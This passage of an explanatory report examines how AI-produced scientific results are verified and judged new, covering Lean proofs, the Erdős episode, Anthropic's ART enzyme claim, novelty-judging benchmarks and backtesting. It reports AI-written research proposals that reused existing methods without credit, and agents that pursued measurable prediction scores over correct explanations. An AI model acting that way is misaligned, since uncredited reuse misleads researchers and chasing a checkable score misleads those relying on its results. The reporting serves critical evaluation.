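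A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. About 290 of OpenAI's October results had Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily be misled. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

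The December papers need the same care. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many. The Lean proof follows the monopole route, so the lasagna proof had not yet been formalised. Morrison joked that "maybe it is nonsense!" and started a public project to formalise it.

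According to Aaronson, by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, but several results without one had been withdrawn. A sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code.

Lean doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important. Some AI solutions to Erdős problems, for instance, turned out to have been published already. Both were easy to judge for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had wanted a proof since 1859 and would have noticed an earlier one.

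### Proof indigestion

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics, told Google DeepMind that he expects "serious 'proof indigestion'" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of OpenAI's 722 papers, understanding them all would take about 60 years of work.

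Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without an AI's help, and asked one of OpenAI's own models to assemble a key claim from passages all over it. Alpöge released no readable paper. Two days later, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Aaronson expects it will be years before people can explain the ideas themselves.

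AI can also make proofs easier to understand. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The shorter version is still far too long for most people to read, but it suggests that much of the original was unnecessary.

A human proof of the same hypothesis shows how slow it is to check a proof by reading it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and thought it looked good so far. According to Torres, the draft was 940 pages long, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Those reports might be wrong, but a formal proof would have avoided the dispute.

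### Does the lesson carry over?

Enthusiasts might reason that if AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it can surely find a cure in the medical literature. Mathematics does show that agents can search an enormous range of possibilities and build long arguments. But at least four features helped them, and medicine has little of any of them:

1. Checking is cheap and almost unlimited. An agent can try thousands of wrong steps overnight and discard them all at little cost.
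2. No data are missing. The definitions and axioms settle whether a proof is valid, and no unpublished experiment can overturn it.
3. Length doesn't weaken a proof, because the kernel checks every step.
4. Many of the questions were already precise, and experts already agreed that they mattered.

Small error rates compound across a chain of claims from papers, just as they do when an agent retrieves data several times. A formal proof avoids this problem even if it has a million steps.

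The small Lean theorem above has the same logical form as Swanson's argument. Let A be "the patient takes fish oil", B "the patient's blood becomes thinner" and C "the patient has fewer attacks". Lean would confirm that A implies C if A implies B and B implies C, but it could not show that thinner blood prevents attacks, and in medicine the doubt is usually about links like that one.

Old ciphers fall between mathematics and medicine. A cipher poses an empirical question, because somebody wrote a particular message. The solution cannot be proved from axioms, but a readable message is strong evidence that it is right. A simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy implies that around 30 letters of English are usually enough to leave only one key that produces sensible text. With ten letters, many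 keys would produce something readable, and an AI could choose a wrong one that looked convincing.

Confirmation therefore depends on having enough data to rule out the alternatives. Bode's rule for the planets was based on so few data points that other rules could have fit them too. A large dataset can allow a stricter test, because a wrong explanation will probably fail on data the analyst held back. This makes prediction from stored data the most promising place to look for results outside mathematics. Stored data is less useful for identifying causes, since even data on millions of patients may not show whether a high reading causes a disease or results from it.

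Slow experiments may not be the only obstacle, however. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 problems from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics, and asked them to find a mechanism that explained puzzling observations. For each problem, the agents could run up to 1,000 rounds of experiments within four hours, mostly in simulators. If slow experiments were the only obstacle, the agents should have done well.

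The two best agents scored 47.4 percent on prediction, close to the 48.8 percent for the mechanisms that human scientists had found. The agents did much worse on scientific insight, which Geng and colleagues measured by whether a mechanism could answer questions that experts considered important. The best agent scored 42.4 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for the scientists' mechanisms. Every agent also proposed mechanisms that violated the field's basic assumptions on at least 10 of the 26 problems.

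The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their mechanisms came from published research rather than a four-hour session, and some of the insight questions came from that same research. Two AI models also did the judging. Even so, the agents mostly worked on improving their predictions, which they could measure, and ran too few experiments to find out why the predictions succeeded. An agent that works only towards passing the check in mathematics still ends up with a proof, whereas in these simulated sciences it could end up with accurate predictions and the wrong explanation.

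## How can anyone tell whether an AI's finding is new?

No search can prove that a finding is new, because it could have missed a single earlier paper that reports the same result. This is true even of a result with a formal proof, where a computer can check every step. The problem arose in different ways with three well-known AI results from 2025 and 2026.

### A decade's question, answered in two days

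José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade studying how stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species. Cf-PICIs exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head carries its DNA, and its tail latches onto a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most tails fit only one species or a few close relatives, yet the team had found the same cf-PICIs in quite different species.

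The team found that this happens because the elements make their own heads, which can pick up tails from many kinds of phage, including phages that infect other species. A different tail lets the element into a different bacterium. Before publishing this, Penadés asked Google's Co-Scientist the same question. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, with the team's explanation at the top. Penadés told the BBC that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google replied that it did not.

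The system had been given a good start, however. Penadés and his colleagues at Google describe the prompt in a companion paper to the Co-Scientist study. It was a one-page summary of the field that drew on two published papers, and one of these was the team's own 2023 paper on cf-PICIs. The title of that paper includes the words "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Most of the explanation was therefore already available:

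| Piece of the explanation | Where the system could find it |
|---|---|
| The same elements occur in different species | The question itself |
| The elements make their own heads and take tails from phages | The 2023 paper |
| The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Textbooks |
| The heads can take tails from phages of other species | Only in the team's unpublished work |

Penadés said much the same to *New Scientist*: "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

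The team did not take the last step right away, though it looks short. In 2023 they thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the heads can leave the cell and pick up loose tails outside. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer quickly partly because it did not account for a limit the experts believed in.

The contrast between two days and a decade is also misleading. The team spent part of the decade discovering the elements and doing the experiments that confirmed the explanation, while Co-Scientist only proposed it. Penadés had also chosen a question he knew had an answer.

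If an answer is unpublished, that shows only that the system didn't copy it from a paper. To judge how much the system added, a reader has to compare the answer with what the prompt and the supplied papers contained. Here the system added one useful inference that linked published facts, which is the kind of thing Swanson was looking for. The inference was also a rediscovery, since the team already knew it.

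### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. The website's label "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

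Mark Sellke, one of the researchers who ran the search, had more carefully written that it took thousands of queries to GPT-5 and that the ten problems were "listed as open". Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" made a successful literature search sound like ten mathematical discoveries.

The search was still worth doing. It corrected the list, so nobody will spend months on those ten problems unaware that they are solved. It also recovered results that specialists had lost track of, whose proofs may contain methods that work elsewhere. These solutions are hard to find with keywords because a paper can settle one of Erdős's questions without mentioning him, perhaps in different notation or while proving another theorem. A language model can recognise the same question in different words.

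A problem's presence on a list of open problems is therefore weak evidence that a solution to it is new, because the list's curator may not know of earlier solutions. But the episode also shows that a model can be good at finding earlier work. Asking GPT-5 to look for existing solutions to a problem that an AI had just "solved" might have prevented a false announcement.

### What Claude's agents found

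The third dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biologists use them in many laboratory techniques.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team gave the agents a single brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with these enzymes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

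The system in the announcement came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, compared them with systems biologists already knew, and searched for earlier papers before writing its report.

Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes its three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a repeat about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, has a similar-looking array that stores short guides, each directing an enzyme to a particular piece of DNA. But ART lacks the *cas* genes found near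 CRISPR arrays.

Some evidence suggests that the array has a function. Anthropic's scientists found that the phage copies it into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which would be a lot for a sequence with no function. Only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

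Most of the biology is still unknown. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, that it works on these RNAs, or what the system does for the phage. Nobody has shown that it can edit a gene.

### How much did people direct?

Anthropic's original announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), states that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with other statements from the company. The announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. The technical report describes a first phase in which agents searched without human help and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude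 wrote and ran the code."

These statements are compatible if "discovered" refers only to the first phase. Even then, people had chosen the enzyme family and the database, which narrowed the search a great deal, much as Penadés's prompt did for Co-Scientist. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his view that such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

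### Who saw the repeats first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who disputes the claim, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the unusually large "jumbo" phages that carry them. The team had not published its findings, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

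*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a *New York Times* article, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and said of the repeats, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." The date for the repeats matters more, because Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and bases its claim to novelty on the array and the partner gene. Even that later date is before spring 2026, when Anthropic formed its research group. If Mestre's records support him, ART is a rediscovery.

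Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". That could be true without contradicting Mestre, who says his team knew about the system, not that it had published anything. Other researchers may also have known about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems."

Whether Claude learned of the system from Mestre's conversations is a separate question. Mestre told the *Times* he was worried that his information "was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre later told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on existing knowledge and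 human guidance to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

The session transcripts suggest how an agent could have found the repeats without a leak. A long row of repeats is visible to anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA, and Yoon and colleagues report that an agent was looking at it. But a transcript can't show what a model had already learned in training, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether there was a leak, although Anthropic's denial is specific and nobody has produced evidence against it.

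The agent searched the literature before filing its report, but even a thorough search could not have found Mestre's unpublished drafts. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed Anthropic's preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but one eminent scientist's review was not enough to establish that it was new. The few people who study these enzymes were the most likely to know about earlier work.

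### Is finding the pattern the easy part?

Some biologists argue that ART would hardly count as a discovery even if nobody had seen it before. According to *Media Monitor*, the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed a widely shared post that called spotting such a pattern the easy part.

The history of CRISPR supports this objection. Japanese researchers reported its strange repeats in 1987, but experiments didn't show until 2007 that bacteria use them to remember and resist viruses. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. A finding like ART is comparable to the 1987 paper, and most odd repeats presumably don't lead to anything as important as CRISPR.

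Yoon and colleagues make a reasonable case that the first step is also hard at this scale. An ordinary program sorts sequences by features specified in advance, so it misses anything unexpected. An expert can notice the unexpected but cannot read billions of sequences. If agents can notice the unexpected at that scale, they remove a real obstacle. The objection therefore applies more to the word "discovery" than to the method. The agents produced a promising candidate, and finding out what it does will take more experiments.

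Anthropic has since posted the technical report on the preprint server bioRxiv, on 11 October, and modified its announcement on 28 October. The web page's title, now Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), no longer includes "with CRISPR-like repeats", and its new short description calls the function "still unknown". But the heading on the page still mentions the CRISPR-like repeats, and the introduction still credits Claude with a novel system. Neither the new title nor the new description addresses Mestre's claim.

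### Can a language model judge novelty?

Many agents rely on a language model to judge novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these judgements are, using papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. It included only papers whose reviewers did not disagree about originality. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, these were 154 highly rated papers that reviewers had praised as original and 145 poorly rated papers whose originality they had disputed.

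The team also had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 154 ideas, giving it only the name of a research area and an instruction to propose something novel. The team assumed that each idea was less novel than a praised human paper in the same area. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from the AI. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, including 25 that the team's strongest judge of pairs had got wrong.

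Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then acted as judges, and small changes in wording had large effects. One prompt told the model that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked it to pick the novel one. Another asked the same question without mentioning the reviewers. When one idea in each pair came from an AI, leaving out the reviewers reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to less than 50 percent. The model gave different verdicts on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, so this instability is real even if some of the team's labels are wrong.

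Testing a judge on human papers doesn't show how steady it will be on AI-generated ideas. On human papers, the same change of prompt shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both models only on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge, even though it was the less steady of the two on AI-generated ideas.

Some judges did well, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88.9 out of 100 on the set that included AI ideas when it assessed one idea at a time. The score averages performance on novel and unoriginal ideas, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same answer. But the researchers needed an answer key to identify the good combinations of model and prompt, and somebody with a truly new candidate doesn't have one.

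Letting the judge read related papers helped only some models. The team looked at ten cases in which reading five abstracts changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one, the model first called a combination of two concepts novel, and the reviewers agreed. After seeing separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This error would be especially damaging in a search for latent breakthroughs, because Swanson's links are all combinations of existing ingredients. A judge that reasoned this way would have rejected fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome after seeing one paper on fish oil and one on Raynaud's.

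A model also made the opposite error. It had correctly called an idea a broad combination of known parts, but after reading the five abstracts, it decided that the idea was new compared with those papers. An idea can look very original if the search misses a relevant paper.

More searching did not solve the problem. The team gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches and a large reasoning budget. It scored 78, 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two systems built to judge novelty also scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt.

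These results weaken many claims that one idea-generating system is more creative than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of stronger and weaker models, changing only the judge's prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. A reported advantage of 10 or 20 points could come from the wording of that prompt.

The study is limited to machine learning papers, and its answer key records whether reviewers considered a contribution original enough. It doesn't record whether somebody had already found the result, which is what Bloom and Mestre were disputing. A model might be poor at matching reviewers' judgments but good at finding an earlier paper, as GPT-5 was with the Erdős problems.

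A second benchmark suggests that models also overrate novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) gave several models an idea, related papers and a scoring guide. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 out of 5 and looked for some novelty even when there was none. An agent that used one of these models to filter its own ideas would keep too many.

### How far do agents move from their sources?

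If agents mostly produce small variations on the papers they read, a checker should expect to find similar ideas already in print. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured this with the 219,655 ideas mentioned earlier, which covered 155 research areas in 12 fields. For each idea, an agent started from five related papers, and in four of the five frameworks it could also search for others published up to that time. Agents in all five frameworks were told to be original.

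Tang and Yang represented each idea and paper by a list of numbers, as in the thermoelectric study, and measured the distance between the lists. The distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. They compared the five starting papers with later human-written papers that cited at least one of them.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
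| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The first difference is only 7.5 percent, but it appeared in every field except mathematics. The second appeared in all twelve fields. Using a more capable model did not help. GPT-5.4's ideas were closer to the starting papers, and more like each other, than those from the four smaller models in the study. Instructions to be bold had mixed results. Agents in one framework, Agent Laboratory, were told to propose something "unlike anything seen before". Their ideas were the furthest from the starting papers but also the most similar to each other.

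The comparison with later human papers is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a researcher may cite a paper in passing in an article about something else, and that article would count as a human idea that had moved a long way. Distance is also different from novelty. Einstein's theory of gravity would presumably have been far from the physics papers of 1907, but nonsense would have been far from them too. Penadés's explanation was new to the literature even though it was only a small step from the 2023 paper.

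Ideas from different models in the same area were only slightly further apart (0.570) than the AI ideas as a whole, and still closer together than human papers. Two laboratories that put the same question to different agents may therefore get much the same answer. As more researchers use agents, the chance will grow that someone else already has the same unpublished candidate finding.

### An earlier search for copied ideas

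In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research proposals for similarities to earlier work. The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 (24 percent) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers.

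None of the proposals credited its source, and plagiarism detection software did poorly at catching them. Such software mostly looks for matching text, and a model can describe someone else's method without copying a sentence.

With only 50 proposals, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. The proposals also came from 2024-era models and concerned research on language models, so the figure may not apply to today's agents or to biology. The experts' instructions may matter more than the exact number. Si and colleagues' experts judged how novel each idea seemed, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts tried to find where each idea came from. Searching for an idea's source is the better way to check whether it is new.

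### How to check whether a finding is new

A failed search reduces the chance that a finding is old, but by an amount that depends on how good the search is. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that somebody has already published a result, and that a search would find the paper 80 percent of the time if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the result is old falls to about 8 percent:

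(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08

A second search that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons would reduce it to less than 2 percent. But if the second search uses the same words in the same database, it will probably miss the same paper, and the chance will stay near 8 percent. A good check therefore consists of several *different* searches:

1. Write down exactly what is supposed to be new. For Penadés's question, that would be the claim that heads can take tails from phages of other species. For ART, it would be the array and the partner gene, since the enzyme was already known.
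2. Search by mechanism as well as by name. A search for "ripasudil" and "dry macular degeneration" might find nothing. A search for ROCK inhibitors and phagocytosis in retinal cells would find the earlier paper on Y-27632. Because agents tend to stay close to their sources, the checker should also read the papers that those sources cite and the later papers that cite them.
3. Translate the idea into the vocabulary of other fields. What a biologist calls a mixture of hidden cell types, a social scientist may call a latent class model. Language models are well suited to this step, since they can suggest other names for the same idea and read papers in other languages.
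4. Search patents and theses. Companies often describe a use for a drug in a patent and never write a paper about it. The patent may name a whole class of compounds instead of the one in question, so a search for the drug's name can miss it. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and universities sometimes keep a thesis private for a year or more, so recent work may still be out of reach.
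5. Ask the groups most likely to hold unpublished work. The authors of the closest papers are the obvious people to start with, along with their recent doctoral students and anyone who has given a talk on the subject.

At each step, a model can gather earlier papers that might contain the claim, but a person should read the closest ones and check whether each already contains it. This is easier to judge reliably than whether the idea feels novel.

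The last step is awkward because asking about a finding may reveal it. Before asking, a group can deposit a dated description with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of the description, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but the group can later reveal the text and show that it produces the same code. The group can then begin with a general question, such as whether anyone has noticed anything unusual next to the reverse transcriptases of jumbo phages. A team that answers yes can support its claim with its own dated files.

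The first four steps cost little, so they should come before any expensive experiment. The fifth takes other people's time, so it makes more sense for the few candidates that have passed a first test. ART had passed a first test before Anthropic announced it. If nobody replies, the finders can claim only that they know of no earlier description, and they should list the databases they searched and the groups they asked.

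## Can the claim be tested on discoveries already made?

It may take years to learn what ART does, and nobody can be sure that a new finding really is new. Past discoveries avoid both problems, because scientists already know whether they were right and when they first appeared. A researcher can turn back the clock and see whether a system would have found them. This test is a temporal holdout, and it has four steps:

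1. Fix a date, such as the end of 2014.
2. Give the system only papers and data from before that date.
3. Have it write down its predictions and rank them.
4. Compare the predictions with what scientists found afterwards.

Traders test investment strategies on old prices in the same way and call it backtesting. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) adapts the idea to science and tests it in astronomy. It also cites a warning from finance about backtest overfitting, which means trying many versions of a strategy on the same history and keeping the best one. With enough versions, one will probably score well by luck. Developers therefore need to settle on a system before they look at the later papers.

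### Precision at k

A common way to score a ranked list is precision at k, the share of the top k predictions that came true:

precision at k = (correct predictions among the top k) / k

Suppose that in 2014 a field had 1,000 untested pairs of a drug and a disease, and trials over the next ten years showed that 20 of them worked. A system ranks all 1,000, and three of its top ten are among the 20. Its precision at 10 is 30 percent. Random picks would average 2 percent, so the system's precision is 15 times the chance rate. Ten random picks would include three or more working pairs less than once in a thousand tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

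But chance is a weak baseline. If a simple rule picks the ten pairs with the fastest-growing number of papers, and two of those work, the system beats the rule by only one pair, which could easily be luck. The score also doesn't count the 17 of 20 working pairs that the system missed.

Three of the top five materials in the 2009 thermoelectric ranking turned out to be thermoelectric, so its precision at 5 was 60 percent. This is a good score, but it is based on only five predictions.

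### Predicting astronomy after 2014

The recent test closest to Swanson's method comes from astronomy. Blagoy Rangelov, a physicist at Texas State University, built a system that looks for untested links in the literature on X-ray binaries. These are pairs of stars in which a black hole or neutron star pulls gas off its companion, and the hot gas gives off X-rays. *Sibyl*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes how the system collected 14,400 papers, extracted more than 11,000 claims, and wrote 60 predictions using only the literature from before 2015. One prediction was that galaxies with fewer heavy elements have brighter X-ray binaries for the same rate of star formation.

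A prediction counted as confirmed if an independent later paper found the effect in the predicted direction, using data that did not exist before the cutoff.

| Outcome | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 11 |
| Refuted or weakened | 4 |
| Only partly testable so far | 22 |
| Untested | 23 |

The published hit rate is 11 out of 60 predictions, or 18 percent. The 60 include 45 whose outcome is unclear from the later literature. Among the other 15, the hit rate is 73 percent.

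Even 73 percent is weak evidence, because a guess about direction is right half the time, and 15 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about 6 percent of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the more specific predictions, such as a delay of 30 to 60 million years between star formation and the X-rays that follow it. Rangelov plans to compare the system with random pairs of claims and with a human expert, but has not yet done either.

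Rangelov also tried to get a new result from existing data by directly testing one prediction on published measurements of 19 neutron stars. The expected relation appeared with a p-value of 0.013 under an assumed scaling law, but the p-value rose to 0.092 without it. Nineteen stars were too few to settle whether the prediction holds.

### How the future leaks into the past

A backtest's reliability depends on how well its cutoff keeps later findings from the system. If the answer leaks in through the training data, the search tools or the question itself, the system may be recalling the discovery rather than predicting it.

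An audit found leakage in Rangelov's backtest. Four of the 11 confirmed predictions cited papers from after the cutoff, in sections meant to contain only earlier work. Dropping those four leaves 7 confirmed out of 56, or 12.5 percent, which is why *Sibyl* calls the rate robust.

That is too generous, because the audit could catch only leaks that left a citation. The paper describes the confirming studies as ones "the system never observed", which is true of its reading list. But Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet, the language model that wrote the predictions, on text from long after 2014. The model could have learned the later findings in training and used them without citing anything. It also judged which predictions had come true.

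According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question.

### Forecasting 4,760 advances

A simpler precaution is to test models on events from after their training ended. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances from benchmark records and lists of prominent papers. The team turned these advances into 17,429 questions of four kinds and tested six models on them, the newest being GPT-5.4.

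One of the advances, reported in December 2025, was a new type of compound that strengthened pain relief from the opioids morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by the end of 2025 and gave November 2029 as the likely date. It also chose incorrectly among four possible mechanisms.

It usually did better on mechanisms. These are its results for events after its cutoff:

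| Task | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the approach that worked, from four options | 79.2% | 25% by chance |
| Judge whether a stated result will be achieved | 49.1% | 50% by chance |
| Propose a solution without any options | 5.0 out of 10 | |
| How closely its solution matched the real one | 3.3 out of 10 | |

The gap between the first row and the last matters most here. A model that recognises a good idea among four can help a scientist who already has four ideas, but a search for latent breakthroughs has no list to choose from. The last score may be somewhat too low, since a proposal could be good and still differ from what the scientists did.

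The 49.1 percent score can't be entirely due to the difficulty of predicting the future, because GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3 percent on events from before its training cutoff, some of which it had presumably read about. Many of the false statements were slightly altered versions of true ones, so the questions may mostly test fine details.

All six models also expected advances to come later than they did, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. On a subset of 500 events, Wu and colleagues compared a web search limited to older material with an unrestricted one. The restricted search raised GPT-5.4's score for dates after its cutoff by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. They treat the 0.44 gain as a gap in forecasting ability, but it also measures how much unrestricted search can inflate a backtest score, since the model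 can find the publication date online.

Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o, one of the models tested. But GPT-4o's training ended in 2023, while the participants answered after the events had happened. Although the participants were told to skip anything they recognised, they may still have vaguely remembered some of the advances.

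The study has a more basic limit as a test of latent breakthroughs, because many of its advances depended on new experiments, like the one on mice. A model that can't predict the outcome of an experiment might still be good at combining published results. In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a skill closer to that one, finding the earlier work that inspired a known discovery. They report that models "excel" at it in every discipline tested. But making a discovery also requires seeing what follows from the earlier work.

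### Giving agents the question but not the answer

Rediscovery tests go further than forecasting because the agent has to do the research. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took 30 published studies of how language models behave and gave agents only the research question, the data and some limits on the method. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

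The team split each agent's conclusions into separate claims and compared them with the paper's. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match, and recall is the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovered. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent with 60 percent precision and 50 percent recall would score about 55 percent. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 percent, and its results varied widely between runs.

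Agents did worst when they had to design a control. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, put back only a race label, and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, so they couldn't tell what had caused any difference. No agent averaged more than 34.2 on that task.

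An agent might also lose points for a valid discovery that the original paper didn't contain. Wang and colleagues found that plausible alternatives made up at most 10.9 percent of the claims marked wrong. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question. Leakage is harder to rule out. Agents showed no consistent advantage on papers from before their models' cutoffs, but some groups in that comparison contained only one or two papers.

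The team ran most of these tests in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) uses newer models and a system called Station, in which six agents choose their own research directions and a supervising agent discourages them from switching to easier questions. Station recovered an average of 62.7 percent of the withheld findings across three recent machine learning papers. OpenAI's Codex recovered 15.4 percent with a similar amount of time for experiments.

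The models may have seen at least one of these papers in training. But Station recovered 75.8 percent of the oldest paper's findings, while another system using the same models, one at a time, recovered at most 19.2 percent. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain Station's result, and how the agents organise their work seems to matter a lot.

EurekaBench, the set of 26 problems on which agents predicted well but explained poorly, comes closer to open research because scientists have only partly solved its problems. The best agent scored 42.4 percent on the benchmark's 306 insight questions, but part of that score depended on the judges being able to run further simulations to find out what the agent's proposed mechanism implied. Without the simulator, the judges gave the same agent only 22.7 percent. A fusion expert who reviewed the agent's work on a reactor problem compared it to that of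 a master's student.

Geng and colleagues also showed the agent the insight questions in advance on two of the problems. The insight part of its score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. This shows how much a well-chosen question can reveal about the answer, and every rediscovery test starts from a question that somebody already knew was worth asking.

### Models that have read only old texts

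One way to prevent leakage is to train a model from scratch on old writing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931 and notes that it could be tested similarly on later inventions, such as the helicopter and the photocopier.

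They describe such models as "contamination-free by construction", but that is hard to achieve in practice. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*, notes that the 1930 model sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents can carry the wrong date, and libraries can introduce errors when they digitise them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures contamination by questioning a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and checking for correct answers about events after the cutoff.

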